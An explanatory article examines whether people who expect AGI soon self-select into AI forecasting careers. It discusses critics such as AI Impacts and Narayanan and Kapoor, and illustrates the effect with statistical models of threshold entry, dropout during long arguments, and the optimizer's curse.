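# Self-selection of people expecting transformative AI into AI forecasting careers

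## The argument that people who expect AGI soon become AI forecasters

AI forecasters estimate how quickly artificial intelligence will improve and what will follow. They publish probabilities, data, mathematical models and written scenarios, mostly for policymakers, journalists and AI developers. Many of the best-known forecasters expect drastic change within a couple of decades, and observers disagree about why. Studying the question may have given them good reason to expect it. Or perhaps few people would become forecasters unless they already expected drastic change, in which case the field's agreement partly reflects who joined it.

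This kind of sorting is self-selection, in which people join a group because of some trait, here a belief about AI. Selection bias is the error of interpreting such a group's opinion as if its members had joined regardless of that opinion. For example, nearly everyone polled at a chess club would agree that chess is a good game, but the result is no reason to think better of chess. A self-selected group can still be right. Seismologists know a great deal about earthquakes, even though people enter the field because earthquakes fascinate them.

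Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all human cognitive work. Definitions vary. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, mentions a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise. Transformative AI is a looser idea, which Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* defines as AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Their risk estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Neither estimate determines the other. For example, someone who expects AGI in five years may think it safe.

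### What AI forecasters do and who employs them

AI forecasting is a small and young occupation. The nonprofit Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It now tracks models and hardware, builds benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), runs its own evaluations and sells research to companies and governments, as its director, Jaime Sevilla, explains in *What is Epoch?* (2025).

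The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit with about seven staff, is closer to most people's idea of a forecaster. It wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a quantitative model of AI progress, and publishes its team's probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly measures what AI agents can do. Its staff first estimated that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every seven months, a trend that forecasters then extrapolate. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, studies forecasting itself. Its largest AI project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments).

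Many volunteer forecasters are on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. Sempere observes that forecasting platforms generally pay forecasters badly or not at all, so forecasting stays a hobby and people drop out as their ordinary careers advance. By contrast, *AI Futures Project*, a listing on the job board of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, shows base salaries of $120,000 to $200,000.

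Someone who thinks AGI is three centuries away could apply for AI forecasting jobs, but would see little use in a career spent refining the estimate and would rather do something else. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has a strong reason to apply, and the field's recruiting appeals to such people. Metaculus, advertising for a paid AI forecasting team, described AI's development as among the "most astonishing and significant events of our lifetimes". MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* describes a training route into the work, one track of a ten-week research fellowship, and lists "strong motivation to contribute to AI safety" among the programme's primary requirements. The 80,000 Hours listing appears among organisations it considers promising "for helping AGI go well", an aim that would seem odd to someone who doubts that AGI is coming.

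The filter is probably stronger at some employers than at others. It looks strong at the AI Futures Project, where several staff came from AI safety organisations and all of the group's work concerns the approach of AGI. It looks weaker at the Forecasting Research Institute, which attracts people interested in prediction in general and gets its AI forecasts largely by asking outsiders. Epoch is somewhere in between. Sevilla writes that its staff hold diverse opinions about AI, and their later careers support this. One co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which builds training data for automating work.

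### The argument in steps

Critics rarely set the argument out in full. Put as carefully as possible, it runs like this:

1. Before they study AI closely, people already differ in how soon they expect AGI and how dangerous they expect it to be. Much of the difference comes from temperament, meaning whatever moves a belief other than information about AI, such as general optimism about technology.
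2. People who expect AGI soon, or fear it, take up forecasting more often than people who do not.
3. The evidence on long-range questions about AI is too weak to move entrants far from where they started.
4. So the consensus inside the field largely reports who joined, and it would look much the same whether or not AGI were near.

If the argument is right, a hundred forecasters who agree provide little more evidence than a few of them would, but their forecasts could still be correct.

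The argument depends mostly on its third step, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that before seeing some evidence, a sceptic assigns a 5% probability to AGI by a certain date and an enthusiast assigns 60%. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if AGI is coming by that date as if it is not. The sceptic rises to about 10% and the enthusiast to 75%. Both have moved by the same amount in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*) for a probability *p*, so the gap between them on that scale is unchanged. If only enthusiasts become forecasters, forecasters will all report 75%. With evidence a thousand times as likely if AGI is coming, the sceptic would reach 98% and the enthusiast 99.9%, so it would hardly matter who became a forecaster.

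Forecasters concede part of the third step. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025), presenting the AI Futures Project's model, write that predicting superhuman AI "inherently requires much intuition and guesswork", though they have found quantitative modelling useful. MATS tells applicants that people often make key decisions about AI before strong empirical evidence emerges. Both statements concern forecasts of highly advanced AI. Shorter-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, are answered within months, so a forecaster who starts out wrong has a chance to notice.

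The argument also depends on why some people expected AGI soon in the first place. If early differences in belief come from temperament, selection favors a temperament. But if some people expected AGI soon because they had read the early signs correctly, selection also brings in good judges, and the field's consensus deserves more weight. A critic therefore has to show both that believers join the field and that what led them to believe had little to do with the truth.

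### AI Impacts on optimistic experts

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated page by the research group AI Impacts, gives an early written version of the argument, about AI researchers rather than professional forecasters. A companion page, published on 29 May 2015 and last updated in September 2017, links to it as the main article on the subject (AI Impacts, 2015), so the argument dates from 2017 at the latest and probably from 2015.

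AI Impacts attributes a person's timeline to their knowledge of AI and to "somewhat independent factors", such as general optimism and an understanding of technological history. Optimists about AI enter the field more often than pessimists do. A second selection happens within the field, where people who think human-level AI is feasible soon move into AGI research more often than their colleagues. AI Impacts defines the resulting bias as the gap between what experts predict and what random people would predict if they became equally well informed. This is a good definition because it excludes the effect of what the experts have learned. The division between knowledge of AI and the other factors is less clear, because understanding technological history is also a kind of knowledge and may improve a person's forecasts.

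AI Impacts says the bias arises only to the extent that predictions rest on personal judgement and not on explicit procedures that others can check. Later versions of the argument often omit this condition. AI Impacts also says that AI predictions appear to depend heavily on judgement.

Self-selection into the field skews the average prediction only if researchers and outsiders don't make predictions in proportion to their numbers, and they don't. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and those two groups made 29 of 41 public predictions since 2000. Whether people publish a prediction at all can also depend on what they expect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention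 it and the rest will have no reason to, so a reader who collects the predictions will find only early ones. AI Impacts guessed that biases of this kind shift the median public prediction by less than a decade.

It suggested a larger effect for selection into AI and AGI research, on the order of decades, because AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers. It also included the caveats that "it is hard to exclude expertise as an explanation" and that wishful thinking or the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own projects take) could produce the same pattern.

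The argument is stronger for AGI forecasters than for machine-learning researchers in one respect. A researcher who thinks AGI is far off can still build better translation software, but a forecaster who thinks so has little to do. The argument may be weaker in another respect, because forecasters deliberately practice changing their minds and researchers mostly do not.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on risk estimates

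The best-known version of this argument aimed at forecasters themselves is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They object to using risk estimates to justify costly policies, such as restrictions on AI development. They argue that no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI to provide a base rate, and that no theory lets anyone deduce the probability, so the estimates are guesses expressed as numbers. They suggest that these guesses may be too high partly because of who chooses to become a forecaster.

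Narayanan and Kapoor argue that believing AI can change the world is a main motive for becoming an AI researcher, and that anyone who thinks AI is that powerful can reasonably think it might go badly. They say the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risks seriously, and that a high p(doom) might incline a person to take up forecasting. Although they grant that forecasters are good at responding to evidence, they say there is little evidence on this question, so they suspect that "forecasts are strongly influenced by the priors with which people enter the ...". They also point out that few participants changed their minds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest that paid forecasters to persuade one another.

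Narayanan and Kapoor argue that results can't correct a bias like this when forecasts concern rare catastrophes, whereas a few elections would expose election forecasters who always favoured incumbents. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports anything below 1%, so G exaggerates every risk smaller than that. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor changes only about one in a hundred of G's forecasts, and lowers G's score very little when it does. F's average advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule is therefore of the order of 0.01², or one in ten thousand, which is tiny compared with the chance variation in the scores. To be 95% sure of seeing F ahead, an observer would need roughly a hundred million forecasts, or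 about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

Those figures depend on F and G answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the chance variation would cancel, and under the logarithmic rule roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still more than any forecaster will ever make.

The selection claim has less support than the scoring argument. The essay offers no data on what forecasters believed before they took up forecasting, and its wording is suitably cautious: a high p(doom) "might" draw people in, and the community is "likely" biased. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those aside because, they argue, the people calling for restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule for policy, but determining which way the forecasts err would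 require examining those reasons too.

Some evidence from within forecasting also complicates the argument. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower risk estimates than AI experts did, so any influence that worries about AI have on generalist forecasters did not raise their estimates to the specialists' level. Sempere reports that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked. Both groups had good records on short-range questions. The answer evidently depends in part on which good forecasters an organiser picks, which supports the general worry about selection but does not show that forecasters as a whole lean towards alarm.

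Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly limit their points about bias to existential risk. They consider forecasting milestones, such as benchmark performance or economic effects, more achievable and more meaningful, because past success at it is evidence of future success. Narayanan has since acted on this view by co-authoring the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* report. AGI timelines are an intermediate case between milestones and extinction. Forecasts of AGI can be checked if it arrives, but that may take decades, and people may still disagree about whether what arrived is AGI. Citing the essay against short timelines therefore requires further argument.

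### Four explanations of what insiders believe

If a survey found that AI forecasters expect AGI much sooner than other educated people do, self-selection would explain the difference, but so would three other factors.

The main competing explanation is that forecasters changed their minds after entering the field, because they work with evidence that others never see. AI Impacts points out that if the gap between groups' forecasts is not due to bias, one group has extra information, and someone should find out what it is. Both explanations can be true of the same people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the heads of AI companies "obviously selected to be bullish", but adds that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

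Social pressure could also explain why many AI forecasters expect AGI soon. A newcomer with ordinary views might hear that prediction every day and gradually come to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this effect alongside selection. They call the AI safety community an echo chamber and say that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause.

Career incentives can bias published forecasts without changing anyone's beliefs, if forecasters are reluctant to publish conclusions that would make their jobs pointless. Much of the funding for AI forecasting comes from people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 for the expert panel, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The incentive can also discourage alarm about AI. When Epoch staff left to found Mechanize,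 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that optimists about AI easily find business opportunities that depend on their not changing their minds.

The same episode set off an argument about selection by employers. Leong wrote on the forum in 2025 that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, but agreed that they need varied viewpoints to counter bias. Another user, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that if an organisation hired only people who believed in short timelines, its forecasts would simply repeat the opinions it had hired for. Leong denied having proposed that. But Bouchard had a real example to point to, since one of the Mechanize founders had put AGI 30 to 40 years away while the field around him expected it much sooner. David Mathers suggested hiring people who have long timelines, or none in particular, but still take the risk seriously. That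 would vary the timelines among staff, but their risk estimates would be as strongly selected as before.

The critics' argument depends on self-selection. If forecasters came to their views through learning, the consensus is evidence about AI. If pressure or incentives shaped those views, the consensus is suspect, but recruiting sceptics would not help much, since they would come under the same influences. The field would instead need to change how it works and pays. A survey taken on a single day cannot separate self-selection, learning, pressure and incentives, because all four predict that insiders expect more from AI than outsiders do. To separate them, a researcher needs to know what people believed before they joined, how their views changed afterwards, and what happened to those who left.

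## How self-selection changes a group's average opinion: two models

Self-selection could account for nearly all of the gap in opinion between AI forecasters and other people, or for very little of it. This depends on how widely beliefs vary before anyone joins, how strong a belief a person needs in order to join, and what that belief rests on. Two simple models show how these factors interact. One covers the moment of joining, and the other covers people who give up partway through a long argument. Both use imaginary populations and convenient numbers, so they show how the effect behaves but don't estimate its size among real forecasters.

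### Entry above a threshold

Suppose each person in a large group of educated adults assigns some probability to AGI arriving by a particular date. Their log-odds follow a normal distribution with a mean *μ* of −2 (a probability of 12%) and a standard deviation *σ* of 1.5, so roughly two-thirds of them hold probabilities between 3% and 38%. People become AI forecasters if and only if their log-odds exceed a threshold *c*. Let *c* be 0, which corresponds to 50%, so that people join if they think AGI by that date is more likely than not.

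The forecasters' average log-odds is then

*μ* + *σ* · φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (*c* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *z* is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of *z*. With the numbers above, *z* is 1.33, φ(*z*) is 0.164 and 1 − Φ(*z*) is 0.091, so about 9% of the adults join. Dividing 0.164 by 0.091 gives 1.80, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 2.70. The forecasters' average log-odds is therefore −2 + 2.70 = 0.70, or 67%. (Averaging their probabilities directly gives 65%.) The forecasters on average think AGI is likely by that date, while the population as a whole thinks it unlikely, even though nobody has changed their mind.

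The forecasters also agree with each other much more than the population does. The standard deviation of their beliefs is 0.6, compared with 1.5 in the population, and nine in ten of them give an estimate between 50% and 82%. An outsider might think they agree because they have seen the same evidence, but in the model nobody has seen any evidence since joining.

The people who stay out average about 9%, slightly below the 12% of the whole population. So about nine-tenths of the gap between insiders and outsiders, in log-odds, comes from how far the forecasters differ from the whole population. AI Impacts reasoned similarly that most of the selection bias must be among AI researchers, because they are a much smaller group than the people who don't join the field. It also guessed that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between two groups' predictions. The bias would be larger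 than the gap if working in a field teaches people to expect AGI later than they did at first, because that learning would offset part of the selection effect. AI Impacts grants that expertise could push predictions either way.

Real professions have no sharp threshold for joining. Suppose instead that a person's chance of joining is proportional to their odds, so that someone at 1 to 2 is twice as likely to join as someone at 1 to 4. The forecasters' beliefs then form a bell curve whose mean is higher than the population's by *σ*², which is 2.25 here, and they average 56%. If the chance of joining only doubles when the odds quadruple, they average 29%. In both cases, the forecasters disagree with each other as much as people in the population do. A gradual filter can therefore raise a field's average a lot without making its members agree more, and close agreement in a real field would suggest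 a sharper filter, learning or social pressure.

### Information and temperament

The 67% is misleading only to the extent that the beliefs that brought people in had little to do with knowledge. AI Impacts' division between knowledge and other factors can be put to work here. Treat each person's distance from the population average as the sum of two unrelated parts, one from information about AI and one from temperament. If temperament supplies a share *t* of the variance in beliefs, it also supplies, on average, a share *t* of the forecasters' distance from everyone else. A reader can remove that part:

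corrected log-odds = *μ* + (1 − *t*) × (forecasters' average − *μ*).

The forecasters' average is 2.70 above the population's. If temperament supplies half the variance, the corrected value is −2 + 1.35 = −0.65, or about 34%. The corrected figure is 51% if temperament supplies a quarter of the variance and 21% if it supplies three-quarters. If it supplies none, the 67% stands. If it supplies all of it, the figure falls back to the population's 12%, and the existence of the profession is no evidence about AI.

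The corrected figure estimates what the forecasters would predict if they kept their information but had average temperaments. This is close to what AI Impacts means by an unbiased prediction. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of the field is about *t*, though neither side usually says so. A critic who writes that forecasters' views reflect their priors is claiming that *t* is large and that little has happened since the forecasters joined the field to change those views.

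Estimating *t* is hard for two reasons. First, enthusiasm makes people read, so someone who is excited about technology at eighteen may know far more about AI at twenty-five than a classmate who was bored by it. Their information and temperament have grown together, and how much of their belief to attribute to each is a matter of judgement. Second, researchers usually can't observe either one separately. One remedy is to look for something that draws people into the field regardless of what they believe, such as a training fellowship that happens to open in their city. If recruits who came for convenience hold much lower estimates than recruits who moved across the world, the difference suggests how strongly belief drives entry, but not whether the belief came from information.

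Self-selection can make the forecasters' average too high even when *t* is zero. Suppose that each person in the population sees a demonstration of a different AI system. Some demonstrations go well by luck and others badly, and the people who saw good ones become forecasters. These forecasters have real information and ordinary temperaments, but their average is too high because it excludes the people who saw failures. So the 67% is right only if outsiders lack the forecasters' information. If outsiders instead have different information that points the other way, a reader should want to hear from both groups.

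### Entering for the stakes

A threshold of 50% is also a strong assumption. People work on pandemic preparedness without thinking that a catastrophic pandemic is more likely than not, because even a small chance of one seems worth a career. Someone might take up AI forecasting for the same reason, while thinking there is only a 5% chance of AGI by the date in question. The threshold *c* is then about −3, and the forecasters' average is about 20%. The table shows how the average changes with the threshold for the same population.

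| Lowest probability at which people join | Share of the population above it | Average among those who join |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 20% |
| 12% | 50% | 31% |
| 27% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 9% | 67% |
| 93% | 0.1% | 95% |

Far fewer than three-quarters of the population become AI forecasters. The threshold determines who would be willing to, while skill, job openings, having heard of the field and other factors determine who does. If those factors are unrelated to beliefs about AI, they shrink the field without changing its average. The bottom row shows the case where only beliefs determine who joins. If one adult in a thousand joined, the field would average 95%, so other filters must account for much of the field's small size.

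The correction is also much smaller when people enter because of the stakes. With a 5% threshold and temperament accounting for half the variance, it lowers the average from 20% to 16%. The people who stay out are the unusual group here, averaging 2%, far below the population's 12%.

Real fields probably mix motives. If half the forecasters joined because they thought AGI more likely than not, and half because they thought a 5% chance was enough, the combined average is about 42%. The Mechanize founder with the long timeline had worked at Epoch, so at least one employer's threshold can't have been very high. The motive also affects which estimate is biased. People who join out of fear of AI are self-selected mainly for high risk estimates, and people who join out of excitement about it are self-selected mainly for short timelines, so one average can be badly skewed while the other is barely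 skewed.

### When evidence overrides the starting point

Now suppose everyone, inside the field and outside it, sees the same evidence and agrees on how strong it is, like the sceptic and the enthusiast in the earlier calculation. If the evidence is 50 times as likely when AGI is not coming by the date as when it is, each person's log-odds fall by the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.91. In the original example, with the 50% threshold, the forecasters' average drops from 67% to 3.9%, and the population's median drops from 12% to 0.27%.

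Both groups now think AGI is unlikely by that date, and for most purposes they agree. But the forecasters' odds are still about 15 times the population's, as they were before the evidence. For someone deciding whether to plan a career around AGI arriving this decade, 3.9% and 0.27% lead to much the same answer. The same difference in estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction could justify very different amounts of spending on prevention. After strong evidence, the effects of self-selection therefore matter more for risk estimates than for timelines.

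Weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Ten independent observations, each 1.5 times as likely if AGI is not coming as if it is, together have a likelihood ratio of about 58 to 1. Forecasters may therefore move far from their priors even if no single piece of evidence about AGI is decisive, unless the pieces are few or not independent. Benchmark results are plausibly not independent, because a single new model can raise the scores on twenty benchmarks, which is closer to one observation than to twenty.

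Evidence can also change who remains. Suppose some evidence is about 2.7 times as likely if AGI is not coming, which lowers everyone's log-odds by 1. If all the forecasters stay, their average falls from 67% to 42%. If those who now fall below 50% resign, three-quarters of the forecasters leave for a good reason, yet the average barely moves, because those who remain average 64%. Few people change jobs that quickly, but the example is a reason to track how many people leave a field and why, since the average opinion of those who stay may not reflect what those who left have learned.

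The gap shrinks much faster when forecasters are estimating a quantity that they can measure repeatedly. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the quantity is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s₀*, and that *n* independent measurements, each with an error of standard deviation *s*, average *x̄*. The forecaster's best estimate afterwards is

*w* · *m* + (1 − *w*) · *x̄*, where *w* = (1/*s₀*²) / (1/*s₀*² + *n*/*s*²).

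The weight *w* on the prior shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For example, two forecasters might disagree about how long it takes for the length of task AI can complete to double, which METR first estimated at about seven months. Before any measurements, one expects four months and the other twelve. Both have an *s₀* of three months, and each measurement also has an error of three months, so *w* is 1/(1 + *n*). After nine measurements averaging seven months, they expect 6.7 and 7.5 months, and their disagreement has shrunk from eight months to 0.8. If they had been more confident at the start, with an *s₀* of one month, they would have needed 81 measurements to come as close.

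The formula requires the errors to be independent. If every measurement relies on the same unrepresentative set of tasks, more measurements will bring the forecasters together on the wrong number. Forecasters who agree that the doubling time is seven months may also still disagree about how many more doublings AGI requires. If one thinks five and another thinks twenty, the first expects AGI in about three years and the second in nearly twelve. No one can measure the number of doublings in advance, so this part of the forecast stays close to the forecasters' priors however much data they collect.

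Forecasters must also know how accurate their measurements are. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) shows how people who update exactly as probability theory requires can still become overconfident. They give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate and too little to information whose precision they underestimate, so on balance they overestimate the precision of their conclusions. This overestimate tends to grow as they get more data.

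A simplified version of the doubling-time example shows how overconfidence can grow. A forecaster believes that each measurement has an error of one month, but the true error is three months. After one measurement, the forecaster reports an uncertainty of about 0.9 months and should report 2.1. After nine, the forecaster reports 0.3 and should report 0.9. Both uncertainties have fallen, but overconfidence has risen from a factor of about 2.2 to about 2.9. Data can therefore bring forecasters' estimates closer together while making the forecasters more overconfident.

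### Dropping out partway through an argument

In the threshold model, people have made up their minds before they join. Many people instead come to expect AGI by working through a long case for it, and some of them stop partway through. The economist Philip Trammell described how this affects the opinion of those who finish. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) brought his description to the forum LessWrong.

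Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments for it. Those who find the round too weak stop there. The others explain their remaining doubts, an advocate replies with a second round, and so on. Each person judges the strength of a round with a random error that averages zero.

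Suppose that 1,000 people start, there are five rounds, and 80% of those who hear each round accept it. Then 800 people hear the second round, 640 the third, 512 the fourth and 410 the fifth, and 328 of them accept the fifth. The claim is therefore believed by 80% of the people who have heard the whole case, but by only 33% of those who started.

The believers' position feels very secure whether or not the claim is true. They can truthfully say that most people who have studied all the arguments agree with them. They can also answer each sceptic individually. The 672 sceptics stopped at different rounds: 200 at the first, 160 at the second, 128 at the third, 102 at the fourth and 82 at the fifth. Four-fifths of the people who heard any given round found it convincing, so each sceptic's reason for stopping looks mistaken to most people who know that part of the case.

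The size of the effect depends most on the assumption that sceptics leave. If half of the people who reject a round keep listening, 656 people hear the last round, and half of them have accepted everything. If nobody leaves, 33% of those who hear the last round have accepted everything, the same share as in the whole group. Paying people to stay until the end, as the organisers of the 2022 persuasion tournament did, should therefore reduce the effect. The effect doesn't require people to quit over one bad step. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, suggested that people may look at all the arguments to different depths and get fed up with the whole thing, and thought that this would make little difference.

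The example also treats everyone as equally easy to persuade. Suppose instead that half of the people accept each argument with probability 95% and the other half with probability 65%, so the average still starts at 80%. By the fifth round, 82% of the remaining listeners are from the easily persuaded half, and about 90% of those who hear the fifth argument accept it. An advocate who has presented that argument only to these listeners will overestimate its strength.

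The model also assumes that the claim depends on the argument in every round. If any one of the five arguments were enough, a person who rejected the first ought to stay for the second, and only about 3 people in 10,000 would reject all five. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the case for AGI soon, or for AI being dangerous, needs every argument to hold or consists of independent arguments for the same conclusion. Some people may also leave before a round that would have answered their objection. If everyone had stayed, and the later rounds had persuaded half of the 590 people who left before the fifth, 62% of the original group would believe the claim instead of 33%.

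Because the model produces a similar consensus for true and false claims, the dropout rate is a better test of whether a claim is true. Suppose people accept each of five rounds of argument 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Believers then make up 90% or 80% of those who hear every round, a difference that is hard to detect in a small field. They make up 59% or 33% of those who started. Anyone who wants to learn from people's reactions to a long argument should therefore count everyone who began it, but this is difficult because people who close a web page after three paragraphs leave no record.

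The filter can also favour a bad argument. Noosphere89 reports that the commenter 1a3orn compares it to an advance-fee scam, in which an implausible opening email deters all but the most gullible recipients. If only 30% of people in the example accept the first round, 300 hear the second, 154 hear the last, and 123 believe. Believers still make up 80% of those who hear the last round, but support among everyone who began falls from 33% to 12%. The number of sceptics who have heard more than the first round falls from 472 to 177, so fewer people can criticise the later steps, and the published arguments may become one-sided. 1a3orn thinks belief systems can develop this way without anyone intending it.

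One way around the problem is to judge the critics' arguments instead of counting the critics. Raemon, another LessWrong user, replied that the complexity of the case for AI risk had for some time been a reason to hold back, since a clever arguer might make a false claim sound convincing. Over about four years Raemon read the critics' replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and concluded that they had often failed to understand or address the main points. Raemon adds that some later critics did engage with most of the real points, but that this did not change the overall picture. This is evidence for the case, because the replies could have turned out to be good. But Trammell's model also predicts that anyone who has accepted every step will find most objections weak, so Raemon's verdict would carry more weight coming from someone who doubted the conclusion. Noosphere89 accepted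 that poor criticism counts in an argument's favour, but thought the filter still strong enough to limit how much anyone can learn from arguments alone.

Noosphere89 also raises a problem with simply trusting the larger group. In some fields a few exceptionally able people make most of the discoveries, and they may see a truth long before others can follow their reasoning. To outsiders, such a group looks just like a small group that has fooled itself. The post quotes a speaker who thinks that because experiment and engineering have mattered so much in machine learning, this pattern is weaker there than in theoretical physics or pure mathematics. If so, there is less reason to defer to a few people who say they can see AGI coming than to a few physicists on a question in physics, but the people predicting AGI have a better opportunity to prove their point with experiments.

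### Why people overrate what they choose

Choosing between options can filter opinions even when nobody sets a threshold or hears a long argument. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) models rational people with differing priors, who would disagree even if they had the same information. Each picks the action that seems most likely to succeed. People are more likely to pick an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate, so on average they are too optimistic about what they are doing. Applied to careers, this means that people in any occupation will tend to overrate its importance, and AI forecasters will tend to overrate how soon their subject will matter.

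*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, another post on LessWrong, gives the size of a related effect. In its example, several options are equally good, and a person's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the best-looking of three options overestimates it by about 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the overestimate is about 2. To compare this with the threshold model, suppose a person estimates the chances of several possible upheavals, each of which really has a 12% chance, and goes to work on the one that seems likeliest. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the person's estimate for the chosen upheaval will average about a third with three candidates and nearly three-quarters with thirty. A person who looks widely for the most important problem therefore needs to be more careful, because a longer list gives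 more chances of a large overestimate.

The correction is to move each estimate towards the average before choosing, moving noisier estimates further. If half of the variation in the estimates is noise, each estimate's distance from the average should be halved. The correction for temperament uses the same arithmetic.

Van den Steen's result shows that a bias of this kind requires no stupidity or bad faith, and that sincere forecasters would not notice it in themselves. It doesn't settle who is right, since an outsider who thinks forecasters are overoptimistic is also relying on a prior. Van den Steen also finds that the same mechanism makes people credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside causes. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier working paper, adds that these biases hinder learning. For example, a forecaster might credit a correct prediction to a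 good model and blame a wrong one on an unforeseeable chip shortage. That forecaster would then learn more slowly than the formulas above imply, even from forecasts that have come due.

Organisations strengthen the effect. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) shows how a firm's members come to think alike, often without anyone intending it, because the firm screens applicants, applicants choose firms whose beliefs they share, and managers direct what employees learn together. The shared beliefs are stronger where employees make important decisions and the manager has strong beliefs, which may well describe a small forecasting group led by a founder with a firm view of AGI. They are also stronger in older and more successful firms, but most AI forecasting organisations are young.

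Van den Steen also finds that shared beliefs persist despite turnover, and that strong cultures may appear linked to good performance because success produces shared beliefs, rather than the reverse. New staff will therefore not necessarily bring new opinions if they come through the same process as the old staff. And if a forecasting team has a good record on short-range questions and a uniform view of AGI, the record may have made its view uniform, and the uniformity is no extra evidence that the view is correct.

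### Discounting the field's estimates

Someone who accepts these models will be tempted to routinely discount what AI forecasters say. In the running example, a reader who thinks that temperament supplies half of the variance turns a reported 67% into 34%. If many readers do this, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes 67% and wants readers to end up there has to report about 97%. When readers notice, they will discount more heavily, and forecasters will have to exaggerate further. Forecasters who keep reporting what they believe lose influence, because readers cut their 67% to 34%.

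Forecasters who have already corrected for self-selection do worse under the standard discount, because their estimates are corrected twice. Suppose one of them reads the critics, corrects a first estimate of 67% and publishes 34%. A reader who applies the standard discount gets 21%. The published number alone doesn't show that the forecaster had already made the correction.

Exaggeration worsens a forecaster's score when questions resolve. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who reports 97% for events that happen 67% of the time can expect a penalty of 0.31 per question, compared with 0.22 for an honest report. The penalty comes quickly for forecasts of benchmark scores but late or never for forecasts of AGI and extinction, so forecasters have the strongest incentive to exaggerate about AGI and extinction, and readers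 have the most reason to discount those estimates.

The correction for temperament describes an average over people who joined because of what they believed, so a uniform discount is also wrong for many individuals. For example, a forecaster might have taken the job for the salary, thought AGI had a 12% chance on the first day, and moved to 67% after three years of working with the data. None of that rise came from selection at entry, so a reader who halves it wrongly discounts three years of evidence. To treat this forecaster differently from a lifelong believer, the reader would need to know what each of them thought before they started.

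## Surveys comparing people inside and outside the field

Few researchers have asked AI forecasters what they believed before they took up the work. Most surveys ask people in different careers what they believe now, and leave readers to compare the answers. The insiders in these surveys are usually AI researchers, leaders of AI safety organisations or employees of AI companies. METR (2025) came closest to studying forecasters, in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. Because everyone assumed the same conditions, any remaining disagreement was about what would follow from them. But eight people can't represent a profession, so most of the evidence on how forecasters differ from outsiders comes from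 related groups such as AI researchers.

### Early comparisons of AI researchers

AI Impacts made an early estimate of the gap by comparing public predictions of human-level AI in the MIRI dataset, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field.

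AI Impacts took these gaps as an upper limit on selection bias because wishful thinking and the planning fallacy would also lead insiders to predict earlier dates, and it saw few reasons to expect a bias in the other direction. Selection bias could be larger than the gap if working in the field has taught insiders to expect AI later.

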